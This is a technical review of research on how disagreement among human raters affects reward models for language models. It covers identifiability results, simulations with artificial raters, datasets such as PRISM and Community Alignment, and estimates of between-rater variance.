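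Streaks can be long, so Aiyer and Shao randomly decide how many answers to collect from each rater before asking anything. They give later terms extra weight to make up for the raters who never reach them. With their settings, a rater answers at most 2.3 times on average for κ = 1, and 57 per cent of raters answer only once. For κ = 5, the average is at most 5.7. These averages do not depend on the gap Δ. They are consistent with the lower bound because it applies to the maximum number of repeats, and a few raters must still answer many times. The number of raters grows as 1/Δ², so halving Δ takes about four times as many people but only a few more repeats from the raters who answer most often.

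Their main simulation used κ = 1 and a population close to the worst case. The table shows the smallest number of repeats, from a coarse list of values, at which each method would rank five alternatives correctly with unlimited raters. The harmonic method asks every rater n times and replaces the usual estimate of the log-odds with the difference between two sums of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

| Gap Δ | Plain average | Harmonic method | Random number of answers: maximum | Random number of answers: average |
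|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 12 | 2.2 |

The jump between the first two rows agrees with the theory, since for κ = 1, differences of up to 0.020 can go undetected when each person gives only one answer.

They also built a more realistic population from about 140,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. They sorted the prompts into 30 clusters, fitted separate scores for each cluster, and rescaled the scores so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005 on average. With the natural mix of prompts, one comparison per rater was enough to rank five models correctly. It failed only after the researchers shifted the mix most of the way towards the hardest one they could construct. The plain average then needed 96 repeats and the harmonic method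 needed four. This suggests that the worst case is rare, but the evidence is weak because the population includes differences between kinds of prompt but none between people who ask the same thing, and because κ = 1 makes everyone fairly indecisive.

In a final test on the hardest mix, the harmonic method found the full ranking in 60 per cent of trials with 32 answers from each of 100,000 raters. The random method needed a million raters, ten times as many, to reach 64 per cent, but they gave fewer answers in total (about 2.3 million instead of 3.2 million). The plain average found the right ranking in 3 per cent of trials with 100,000 raters and in none with a million, because more data made it more likely to produce the wrong order.

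### Choosing among three responses

Changing the question can also supply the missing information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers users whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. If half the users have weights w and the other half have −w, users split 50/50 on every pair of responses, whatever w is, so single choices between two responses do not identify how the weights are distributed across the population.

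A single choice among three answers from each user is enough to identify how preferences vary among users, under fairly mild conditions that Fox and colleagues established in a 2012 econometrics theorem. Suppose half of all users like length and half dislike it, so that a long, a medium and a short answer score 2, 0 and −2 for the first group and the reverse for the second. Users split evenly on every pair, just as they would if everybody were indifferent. But when they see all three answers, only 12 per cent choose the medium one, compared with 33 per cent if everybody were indifferent.

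The conditions are that extreme weights are rare enough, that the features vary freely in a region that includes zero, and that users' tastes are unrelated to the responses they see. The last condition fails if users write prompts that reflect their tastes.

The counterexample concerns only the distribution of the weights, since their average is zero for every w. In this linear model, single choices between two responses can identify the average weights. When two responses have nearly the same features, the probability of choosing the first is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the average weights times the difference in features, because σ is almost a straight line near zero. The data must include many such near-ties, where each answer carries little information.

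Chidambaram and colleagues trained a group of models on one choice per user in an experiment with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the two opposite personalities, the best model in the group predicted 58 per cent of choices after training on three-way choices, compared with 52 and 55 per cent after training on two-way choices. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76 and 77 per cent. A choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two, so part of the gain may be unrelated to identifiability.

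### What information about raters buys and what it costs

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides users into types and proves that one anonymous comparison per user cannot reveal how responses rank by average reward. The result holds for any continuous relation between rewards and choice probabilities, not only the Bradley-Terry model. The paper then examines what a developer gains from knowing more about the raters.

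The cheapest addition is to record which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. The two comparisons can concern different prompts. From them the developer trains a model that predicts both answers jointly, and uses it to estimate V, the variance of the utility difference across users. If D is the average utility difference, the probability that a random user chooses A is approximately

σ(D) + ½·σ''(D)·V,

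where σ'' is the second derivative of σ. Standard training leaves out the second term. In a simulation with three types, including it led the policy to favour the responses with the highest average reward, which standard training had not done.

For a single pair, the corrected model still favours whichever response wins the majority, unless V exceeds 4. This is because the whole expression in the formula minus ½ equals (σ(D) − ½)·(1 − V·σ(D)·(1 − σ(D))), and σ(D)·(1 − σ(D)) is never above ¼. In world 1, where V is 1.3, the correction moves the estimated difference from −0.10 to −0.15, closer to the true −0.245. In world 2, where V is 1.6, it moves the estimate from −0.10 to −0.16, away from the true value of +0.03.

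At the other extreme, one representative of every type judges every pair. Suppose a panel in world 2 has three members of the majority group and one of the minority. All four choose A with probability (1/3)³ × 0.9 = 3.3 per cent, and all four choose B with probability (2/3)³ × 0.1 = 3.0 per cent. Because the Bradley-Terry odds of the individual members multiply, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.118, exactly four times the mean log-odds of 0.029. In world 1 it is −0.98, four times −0.245. Comparing how often the panel unanimously chooses A or B therefore gives the order by average utility without any repeats.

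However, the panel is unanimous in only 6 per cent of cases in world 2 and 8 per cent in world 1, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains a policy directly on the panel's votes must ignore every pair on which the panel disagrees if it is to find the optimal policy with unlimited data. A developer can avoid discarding these pairs by learning a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards, but then needs enough answers to learn each one.

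In a test on Llama-3-8B with three artificial rater types, the unanimous-vote method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. However, new votes were drawn from the three types for every pair until all three agreed. The comparison does not count the discarded votes, and real raters could not answer this way.

### How this fits with the PAC bound

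The proofs above are consistent with the earlier result that one comparison per rater gives the tightest bound for a fixed model, because they concern a different target.

| What the developer wants to know | Is one comparison per rater enough? |
|---|---|
| A finished model's loss on users' choices | Yes, and it is the best design for a fixed total |
| The share of users who would choose A over B | Yes |
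| Which response has the higher average utility | Only with further assumptions |
| How much of the disagreement is lasting | No, some raters must answer at least twice |
| One person's weights on d features | No, that person must make about d comparisons |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the population value of the usual loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. Minimising this loss therefore yields the true choice probabilities if some candidate model can express them, and the closest available approximation otherwise.

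For the pair in worlds 1 and 2, the true probability that a rater chooses A is 0.475. The best rater-blind model predicts this probability and has a log loss of 0.692. A PAC bound guarantees that training on enough raters will come close to this loss. In world 2, a model whose score difference equals the difference in average utility would predict 0.507. It would correctly rank A first, but training would not select it because it predicts choices slightly less well, with a log loss of 0.694.

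When no single reward fits every pair, the closest approximation also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from the groups' answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Even with unlimited data, changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the fitted ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136. A PAC bound does not account for this, because its population loss is defined over new pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs.

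The same limitation applies to rater-aware models that adapt to a new user's answers. A user who has just chosen A will choose it again with probability 57.4 per cent in world 1 and 60.2 per cent in world 2. A developer who has only one answer per rater cannot tell which probability is correct. The version of Barreto and colleagues' theorem that covers new users is consistent with this limitation, since it requires more than one comparison from each rater.

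### When single answers give the right order

One answer per rater is enough to rank responses by average utility if tastes are symmetric around the average. This means that for every rater whose preference for A over B is stronger than average by some amount, another's is weaker by the same amount. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that the response with the higher average utility then wins the majority of comparisons. If the average difference in utility is zero, raters with opposite preferences cancel out and the vote splits evenly. Raising that average makes every rater more likely to choose A, which gives A the majority. Tastes are symmetric in this way under the common assumption that utilities are normally distributed across people.

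Standard training can still go wrong under symmetry when one reward model has to fit many pairs, because it gives more influence to users whose choices are close to 50/50 than to users with clear preferences. Aouad and colleagues therefore choose the model that predicts the most choices correctly instead of the one with the lowest log loss. For linear rewards, the error in the direction of the average weights falls as k^(−1/3) with the number of comparisons k, so halving it takes eight times as many. In a simulation that modelled artificial users on real people and did not assume symmetric tastes, this method reduced the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 12 to 8 per cent.

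One answer per person is also nearly enough when people are indecisive. For κ = 1, the lower bound on distortion is only 1.08 and the largest hidden difference is 0.020. One answer per person is enough if the developer can observe what separates the groups. If the majority in world 2 were programmers and the minority students, and raters stated their occupation, one answer from each rater would reveal the groups' probabilities of 1/3 and 0.9, and the developer could average the log-odds directly.

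The typical failure occurs when a majority mildly prefers one response and a minority strongly prefers the other. If 70 per cent of users prefer A by 1 and 30 per cent prefer B by 4, A wins 51.7 per cent of comparisons even though its average utility is 0.5 lower than B's. A developer cannot detect this from one answer per person, because a population with preferences spread symmetrically around a slight average preference for A would produce the same 51.7 per cent. To check, the developer needs repeated answers from at least some raters. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting single answers from most people and repeated answers from a smaller group, but by Aiyer and Shao's argument, two answers each may be too few to determine which response has the higher average utility.

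## Simulations with artificial raters

Simulations make it easy to study how the number of raters affects a reward model, because researchers can create as many artificial raters as they like and know what each one prefers. Barreto and colleagues ran such simulations alongside their proofs. Their reward-feature model learns shared features and fits personal weights to each user's answers. Its advantage over a model that ignores differences between raters grew when it trained on more raters. But they increased the number of comparisons along with the number of raters, so they did not test the claim that a fixed number of comparisons is best spread over many people.

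### Raters with 13 likes and dislikes

The prompts and responses come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The version used here has 60,829 pairs of responses for training and 985 for testing. A program computes 13 features of each response:

- its length, average sentence length and average word length
- the proportions of vowels, punctuation marks, alliterations, adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns
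- the proportions of words that also appear in the prompt, or that are synonyms or antonyms of words in it.

Each rater has a weight of +1 or −1 for every feature and always picks the response with the higher weighted sum. The model is not given these features and has to learn its own from the raters' choices.

The、parameter p sets how much people disagree. Each weight is independently +1 with probability p, so two users differ on a given feature with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50 per cent for p = 0.5, 42 per cent for the default of p = 0.7, and 12 per cent for p = 0.9375. There are 8,192 possible combinations of likes and dislikes. With 60 raters and p = 0.7, only about 5 per cent of new users have exactly the same tastes as one of the raters, so a model cannot do well by memorising the raters.

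Barreto and colleagues trained Gemma 1.1 2B on choices from groups of 20 to 100 simulated raters, 60 by default. Each time a pair came up in training, the program drew one rater at random and computed that rater's choice. A standard run used 192,000 choices, or about 3,200 per rater with 60 raters. They then drew 500 new users from the same population, fitted weights to a few answers from each, and tested the predictions on new pairs. They repeated each experiment five times with new raters.

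### How many answers a new user has to give

The table shows how often the reward-feature model, with 32 learned features, predicted new users' choices correctly. The last column gives a calculated benchmark for a simple rule that uses the 13 true features. For each user, the rule adds up the feature differences between the chosen and rejected responses over all answers and uses the totals as the user's weights. The calculation assumes the feature differences are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, which is only roughly true.

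| Answers from the new user | Accuracy, with 99% interval | Simple rule that knows the features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% ± 2.2 | 57% |
| 3 | 57.5% ± 1.1 | 62% |
| 5 | 58.9% ± 0.6 | 65% |
| 10 | 70.5% ± 1.8 | 70% |
| 30 | 76.6% ± 7.9 | 79% |
| 50 | 77.7% ± 3.3 | 82% |
| 70 | 78.4% ± 2.2 | 85% |
| 90 | 79.0% ± 1.7 | 86% |

A rater-blind model reached 62.6 per cent without any answers from the new user. The reward-feature model was therefore worse than the rater-blind model for users who gave five answers or fewer. Starting each new user from the average weights of the training raters would probably fix this.

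Beyond 30 answers, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. These artificial users are perfectly consistent, so a model with the right features should keep improving towards 100 per cent. The learned features probably miss some of the 13. Barreto and colleagues expected features that depend on grammar or meaning to be harder to learn than length. The fitting may also have stopped too early, since each user's weights received only a few hundred small adjustments.

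The interval at 30 answers is very wide, which matters because the researchers also used 30 answers as the default when they varied the number of raters and the amount of disagreement.

### Comparison with other models

With 10 answers from each new user, the reward-feature model beat all the alternatives that Barreto and colleagues trained:

| Model | Accuracy, with 99% interval |
|---|---|
| Rater-blind | 62.6% ± 2.5 |
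| Rater-blind features with personal weights ("linear baseline") | 62.9% ± 1.8 |
| Frozen language model with a small shared network, 3 layers | 55.4% ± 3.8 |
| The same with 5 layers | 52.4% ± 2.7 |
| Reward-feature model | 70.5% ± 1.8 |

The linear baseline takes the features of the trained rater-blind model and fits a separate final layer for each user. It gained almost nothing, which suggests that the features have to be learned using information about who made each choice. However, it fits 1,024 weights per user and the reward-feature model only 32, so some of the difference may come from fitting too many weights to 10 answers. The two models with a small shared network, which follow the method of Park and colleagues, reached only 57.1 and 56.2 per cent even with 100 answers per user.

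The rater-blind model performed almost as well as any such model could. Under the same assumptions as for the simple rule, a rater-blind model that perfectly learned the average taste of 60 raters would predict about 63 per cent of new users' choices. The model's remaining errors come almost entirely from giving everyone the same prediction.

Barreto and colleagues also tested in-context learning, in which a language model is given a user's earlier choices in its prompt and receives no further training. With 10 choices in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did about as well as chance. In a second test, the user's choices depended only on helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4 per cent of choices without examples and 62.0 per cent with 10, and GPT-4o correctly predicted 63.9 per cent with 10.

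This is weak evidence against in-context learning. Both models date from 2024, and their prompt was to judge response quality impartially and as objectively as possible. It described the earlier choices as help in understanding the task, without stating that they all came from one person whose taste the models should predict.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models predicted individual evaluators' judgments, with three possible answers. Examples from the same evaluator raised average accuracy slightly, by 2.8 points to 48.0 per cent for harmlessness and by 1.4 points to 51.0 per cent for helpfulness. These averages cover 64 combinations of model, type of example and number of examples, and the examples improved accuracy in 43 of them for harmlessness and 50 for helpfulness.

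### More raters and more disagreement

According to the abstract of the final version of *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), the advantage of the reward-feature model grows with the number of raters and with how much their preferences differ. For raters seen in training, however, accuracy tended to fall as the number of raters grew. Barreto and colleagues explain that each additional rater gives the model another prediction problem to solve at the same time.

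The size of the model may also contribute. With 20 raters and 32 features, the model could use a separate feature for each rater, which would improve its predictions for those raters but not for anyone else. With 100 raters, it has to share features between people. Twenty raters also barely outnumber the 13 true features, so some combinations of likes and dislikes hardly vary within the group, and the model has little chance to learn them.

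An earlier version of the paper shows more directly why disagreement matters. Its features were four qualities scored by GPT-4: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. When most of the 120 raters cared mainly about one quality each, their choices overlapped so much that adaptation hardly helped two of the three test users. When the researchers replaced them with raters from groups with opposite tastes, the rater-blind model did no better than chance, while the reward-feature model did about as well as before.

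A further test dropped the theorem's assumption that raters are a random sample of users. The researchers fixed p at 0.65 for new users and varied it for the 60 raters. The mismatch hurt both models, but hurt the rater-blind model far more, especially as the raters' p approached 0.5. At p = 0.5 the raters' likes and dislikes cancel out on average, so a rater-blind model has no average taste to learn. The reward-feature model does not rely on an average taste, which agrees with Park and colleagues' requirement that raters be diverse rather than representative. The mismatch is mild, though, because raters and users care about the same 13 features.

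The earlier version also tested whether better predictions lead to better responses. Each reward model selected one of 40 responses generated for each prompt. For one of the three test users, the reward-feature model's choice was better 66 per cent of the time, excluding ties, when the model had 30 answers from that user.

### Reward models in place of people

Rules that count adjectives imitate human taste poorly, so for a more realistic test Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as raters. They trained on seven and treated the eighth as a new user. Because these models agree on most pairs, the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of the eight disagreed with the majority, which left 23,614 training pairs and 401 test pairs. With enough answers from the new user, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the rater-blind model.

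The selection of pairs puts the rater-blind model at a disadvantage. Suppose the eight raters split four to four on a pair. Whichever rater is held out, a majority of the other seven favours the response that rater rejected. A rater-blind model that predicted the majority view would be wrong on every such pair. On pairs that split five to three, it would be right in five of the eight rounds. Some of the reward-feature model's advantage may therefore come from the selection. Every round also had only seven training raters, so the test does not measure the effect of adding more.

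### What the experiments show about the theorem

In the experiments, more raters helped with new users, as the theorem predicts. The experiments do not test the size of the bound, because they measure accuracy after adaptation and the bound concerns the log loss. Proposition 2 gives no useful number for a network as large as Gemma anyway.

The simulations also cannot separate the effect of more raters from that of more data. Barreto and colleagues wanted each rater to contribute about the same number of comparisons, so they lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters. The model with 100 raters was therefore trained on five times as many comparisons as the model with 20, with five times as many parameter updates. The additional raters, comparisons or updates could each have improved the features.

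Testing the fixed-budget claim would have taken less computing. If every run had used the standard 192,000 choices, each rater would have made 9,600 in a group of 20 and 1,920 in a group of 100.

Two other simplifications make the results look better than they would be with people:

- **The raters make no mistakes.** Suppose that users gave the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. The simple rule in the first table would need about 2.8 times as many answers to learn a user's tastes equally well. With 10 answers, it would predict about 58 per cent of a user's choices, no more than a rater-blind model would.
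- **Training never runs out of new answers.** A developer who trains for three passes over a real dataset reuses the same recorded choices. Here, the program drew a new rater each time a pair came up, so later passes usually added another person's opinion. This makes overfitting less likely. It also means that several raters judged the same pairs, whereas the theorem assumes a fresh draw of pairs for each rater.

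### An experiment with a fixed total

Proposition 1 is a mathematical result and needs no simulation to confirm it. It implies that one should use as many raters as possible, but it is uncertain whether this carries over to trained neural networks. A suitable experiment would assign each of 48,000 training pairs to one rater, who would sometimes make mistakes, and record one choice per pair before training starts. Only the number of raters would vary between designs, while the pairs and the number of updates would stay the same.

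The table shows the expected results for p = 0.7. The third column gives the accuracy of a rater-blind model that perfectly learns its raters' average taste, when it predicts error-free choices by new users. This calculation uses the same assumptions as before.

| Raters (m) | Comparisons per rater (n) | Rater-blind accuracy (calculated) | Prospects for a reward-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,600 | 59.3% | Too few raters to reveal 13 features |
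| 20 | 2,400 | 62.0% | Barely enough raters |
| 100 | 480 | 63.3% | Enough raters and answers |
| 1,000 | 48 | 63.6% | Enough raters and answers |
| 48,000 | 1 | 63.6% | Too few answers per rater |

For the rater-blind model, most of the benefit comes from the first hundred raters. Going from 20 to 100 raters adds only 1.3 points. Five repetitions could easily miss a difference this small, since the interval for this model above was ± 2.5 points. The experiment would need dozens of repetitions per design to detect it.

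The reward-feature model should do best with an intermediate number of comparisons per rater. Baxter's analysis implies that one comparison per rater is too few to distinguish useful features from random ones. If the experiment confirmed this prediction, the best number of comparisons per rater would depend on the kind of model as well as the budget.

### Other simulations

Two other groups tested nearly the same architecture on artificial raters, but neither varied the number of raters while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models have scored eight responses to each prompt. Each artificial user's taste is a random mixture of the ten. The researchers trained their model on 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 users, then adapted it to 1,000 new users with 9 comparisons each.

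| How much users differ | Rater-blind, new users | LoRe, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Moderately | 87.2% | 93.6% |
| Least | 93.1% | 96.1% |

As in the experiments with 13 features, personal weights help more when people disagree more. Accuracy is high throughout partly because each comparison paired the user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which makes the choices easy to predict.

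*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to simulate raters. In one dataset, each of 84 raters has two traits, such as a preference for concise and formal answers, and judges the same 100 pairs. In another, GPT-4o plays 1,500 participants from PRISM based on their descriptions of themselves, and about 50 of them judge each pair. Accuracy improved steadily with more training data, but the researchers increased the data as a whole, so this result also does not separate the effect of more raters from that of more comparisons.

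They reduced the number of answers a new user has to give by choosing each question to reveal as much as possible about the user's weights. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. To stabilise training, they first looked for patterns in a table of raters and pairs. This step requires several raters to judge the same pair, so it would not work on a collection in which every person judges one new pair.

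### Do language models make good artificial raters?

A language model simulating a person can give plausible answers that differ from what that person would choose. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human rankings of four models in 1,855 trials with 497 participants. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking. Their predictions for individuals were better than chance but less accurate than the participants' own ratings, which identified the participant's top choice in 68.8 per cent of trials.

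Agreement between two simulators does not show that they match real people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) simulates students whose choices are drawn at random, with probabilities set by a language model. A second language model favoured the same answer as the first in 80.7 per cent of comparisons, excluding those that either model scored as a tie. Two of the researchers labelled some comparisons by hand and agreed on only 69.6 per cent of them. Language models may share assumptions about what a certain kind of student likes, and those assumptions may be wrong for real students.

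Simulations are of limited use for planning data collection because the value of extra raters depends on V_b, the variation between people. In a simulation, the researcher chooses V_b through p or through the descriptions given to the language model, so its true size can only be estimated from the choices of real people.

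## Data from real raters

To estimate V_b from people's choices, a developer has to know which choices came from the same person. Not every preference dataset includes this information. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 raters, an average of about 1,500 each, but the published data do not show which rater made each comparison.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something tied to the person's values and two about something controversial. The rater wrote the opening prompt, up to four models answered, and the rater scored each answer on a slider. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation,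 giving two responses at each turn.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset, Community Alignment, from a group based mainly at Meta. Raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses to each prompt. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, and the researchers supplied the rest. For 2,582 prompts, at least 10 people judged the same responses. Aiyer and Shao cite the totals for the third dataset, which consists of votes by visitors to Arena up to January 2024.

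| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Comparisons per rater | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, January 2024 | 90,000 | 240,000 | 2.7 (mean) | Visitors to the website |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) | Prolific, £9 an hour |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) | Labelling platform, $28 to $90 an hour |

In PRISM and Community Alignment, one comparison can involve up to four responses, so it can yield several pairs.

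The number of raters matters a lot for datasets of this size. With the variances from the earlier worked example (V_w = 0.04 and V_b = 0.01), a fixed model's average loss would have a standard deviation of about 0.003 on PRISM and 0.009 on HH-RLHF, even though HH-RLHF has six times as many comparisons. This assumes that each dataset's raters are a random sample of users and contribute the same number of comparisons each.

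### Testing on people outside the training data

Researchers noticed the problem in other language datasets before reward models became common. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* examined three datasets whose annotators write questions or sentences. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote the 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24 per cent. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised the accuracy of the language model BERT by 1.6 to 4.2 points across the three datasets. When the researchers tested BERT on examples from groups of five annotators who were absent from the training data, its accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

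A drop like this could occur because the held-out people wrote harder questions. To check, the researchers removed a prolific annotator's examples from the training data, then swapped 10 to 30 per cent of them back in for an equal number of other people's examples. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so those questions were not inherently hard. Accuracy barely changed in the third dataset, MNLI, which has 402,517 examples by 380 people.

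For reward models, Bose and colleagues ran a similar test on PRISM. They dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and randomly split the rest into 643 seen raters and 643 new users. They repeated the experiment with 20 different splits. Each person contributed fewer than four training examples on average. The reference model in the table is an existing reward model that was not trained on PRISM.

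| Model | Seen raters | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Rater-blind | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The rater-blind model did 3 points worse on new users, close to the 2.8-point drop in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment. But the reference model, which had learned from neither group, also did 1.5 points worse, so unfamiliar raters probably explain only about half of the 3-point drop. The reference model's drop is odd, because random splits should make the two groups equally hard on average.

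PAL gained almost 7 points over the rater-blind model for seen raters but lost 2 for new users, so what it had learned about the seen raters did not carry over to new users. LoRe gained 7 points for seen raters and 10 for new users. The gain for new users is surprisingly large given fewer than four answers per person. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, a similar model still trailed a rater-blind one after five answers, even though the artificial raters never made mistakes. In the later comparison in *One Adapts to Any*, LoRe did slightly worse than a rater-blind model on PRISM's new users, and even the best method was barely better than the rater-blind model. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 10-point gain is weak evidence that personal weights help real users this much.

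Bose and colleagues also used a dataset of Reddit post summaries, in which workers had judged an average of about 4,000 pairs each. They trained on 20 workers and tested on 20 others, using 50 comparisons from each test worker to fit personal weights.

| Comparisons per seen rater | Rater-blind, new users | LoRe, new users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

Here, 50 more answers from each of the same 20 people improved the rater-blind model's accuracy for new users by 4.3 points. This does not contradict the PAC bound, which limits how precisely the data measure a fixed model's loss. The rater-blind model had to learn 4,096 weights from 2,000 comparisons, so it probably needed more comparisons, whoever they came from. LoRe's advantage shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points with the extra data, which suggests that part of it came from learning better from a small dataset.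 The researchers had about 2,000 training pairs per worker, but the experiment does not show whether LoRe would keep any advantage if they used them all.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested personalised responses on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. In each of the last 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers did not know about the change. They preferred the adapted response 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57.4 to 76.6).

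This is good evidence that 15 answers can be enough to produce responses that people like better than GPT-4o's default. A rater-blind reward model might also have improved on that default, and the study does not measure the gain over such a model. It also cannot show the value of adding human raters, because the shared features came from simulated ones.

### How much of the variation comes from the rater?

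The interval in this study extends 9.6 points on either side of 67 per cent, but 420 independent choices would have produced one extending only about 4.5 points. If the researchers calculated the interval from the 28 individual win rates, differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the outcome of a single comparison. With a loss of 0 or 1 for each comparison, V_b would be about 0.05 and V_w about 0.17. These values are imprecise because the study had only 28 people.

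A much larger sample gives a lower figure, though for a different quantity. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a network to describe the difference between two responses with a few readable features, such as whether one of them uses emojis. They then estimated how much each feature affects choices in Community Alignment, letting its weight vary from rater to rater. Raters differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. The weight of this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters, and the next highest was 0.22. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

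These numbers give a rough estimate of V_b for a very simple model. If the weights are normally distributed and 18 per cent of them are positive, the average weight is about −0.38. Suppose a rater-blind model uses only this feature, with the average weight, and the responses in every pair differ by one standard deviation in that feature. The model then gives the response with paragraphs a 41 per cent chance of being chosen, while a rater whose weight is one standard deviation above average chooses it 51 per cent of the time. In ordinary log loss, V_b is about 0.0015 and V_w about 0.034, so differences between raters account for about 4 per cent of the variance, compared with 20 per cent in the earlier worked example.

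For a model with many features, the share could be higher if the same people differ from the average on most of them. The two estimates also concern different models and different responses, and V_b depends on the model and the responses. Together, the estimates suggest that developers should measure V_b for their own reward model instead of borrowing a value from another study.

Once researchers know which feature people disagree about most, they can also personalise that feature alone. Movva and colleagues fitted a common model to the less active half of the raters, then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs for each of the more active raters, whose choices had not influenced the common model. After 16 conversations per person, this improved AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, by a small but statistically significant 1.1 per cent.

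Studies of human ratings more often report how well different raters agree. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated language models' interpretations of what someone had said. With ratings grouped by response, the intraclass correlation for a single rating was between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on the criterion. Roughly half of the variation therefore reflected differences between responses on which raters agreed. The other half combines lasting differences in taste with momentary noise, which can't be separated using this correlation alone.

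*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) studied how people judge emotional situations. Each participant rated 30 scenarios, and agreement between participants was modest. The researchers split each person's scenarios into two halves and checked whether the person departed from the consensus in the same way in both. The correlation was 0.66, compared with about zero when they shuffled the participants' identities. They concluded that most of the variation between raters is structured rather than noise.

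That conclusion may be too strong, because averaging removes much of the noise before the two halves are correlated. If each half's result is an average over 15 scenarios, the correlation would be 0.66 even if only 11 per cent of the variance in individual departures from the consensus were lasting. Some lasting differences also affect ratings but not comparisons. For example, a person who gives every response a high mark consistently departs from the consensus, but may choose the same responses as everyone else.

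### Taste or carelessness?

A rater who clicks without reading also raises a model's loss, consistently enough to add to V_b. The accuracy of a measured loss is the same whether V_b comes from carelessness or from differences in taste. But a developer who mistakes carelessness for taste would build a rater-aware model to predict random choices.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify careless users of a chatbot that sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better. The two responses come from models of different quality, A and B. If attentive users pick A with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

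½ + η·(μ − ½).

η ranges from 0 for a careless user who picks at random to 1 for a fully attentive user. The votes alone do not determine both η and μ. For example, a user with μ = 0.6 and η = 1 picks A 60 per cent of the time, and so does a user with μ = 1 and η = 0.2. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for every user. A developer can estimate μ from a few dozen comparisons by experts.

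This assumption rules out lasting disagreement about the two models. If some users read carefully but prefer B's style, they pick A less often than others do, so the method gives them a low η and the developer discards their votes. The filtered data would then show more agreement than exists among the users.

The method also needs many votes per person. If μ is 0.6, it takes about 265 votes to tell a fully attentive user from a fully careless one with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, while Arena's users averaged fewer than three votes each.

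Developers who hire raters can check attention more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained their raters, included attention tests and had people audit the raters' written explanations. Raters explained their choices in 44 per cent of the comparisons. A sensible explanation is evidence that the rater read the responses, even when the choice is unusual.

None of these checks measures how often people would contradict themselves, which a developer has to know to separate lasting disagreement from noise. In Community Alignment, the prompts that at least 10 people answered show how often two people disagree about the same pair, but measuring self-contradiction requires asking the same person the same question more than once. PRISM doesn't provide either rate directly, because raters write their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues did find groups of nearly identical prompts, including one in which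 seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within such groups, but they saw different responses.

### More people or just more labels?

PRISM tests what happens when a few people choose a language model for many. Kirk and colleagues randomly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative American sample, selected the model with the highest average rating among them, and measured how the whole sample rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the whole sample liked less. The researchers repeated the test with the British sample.

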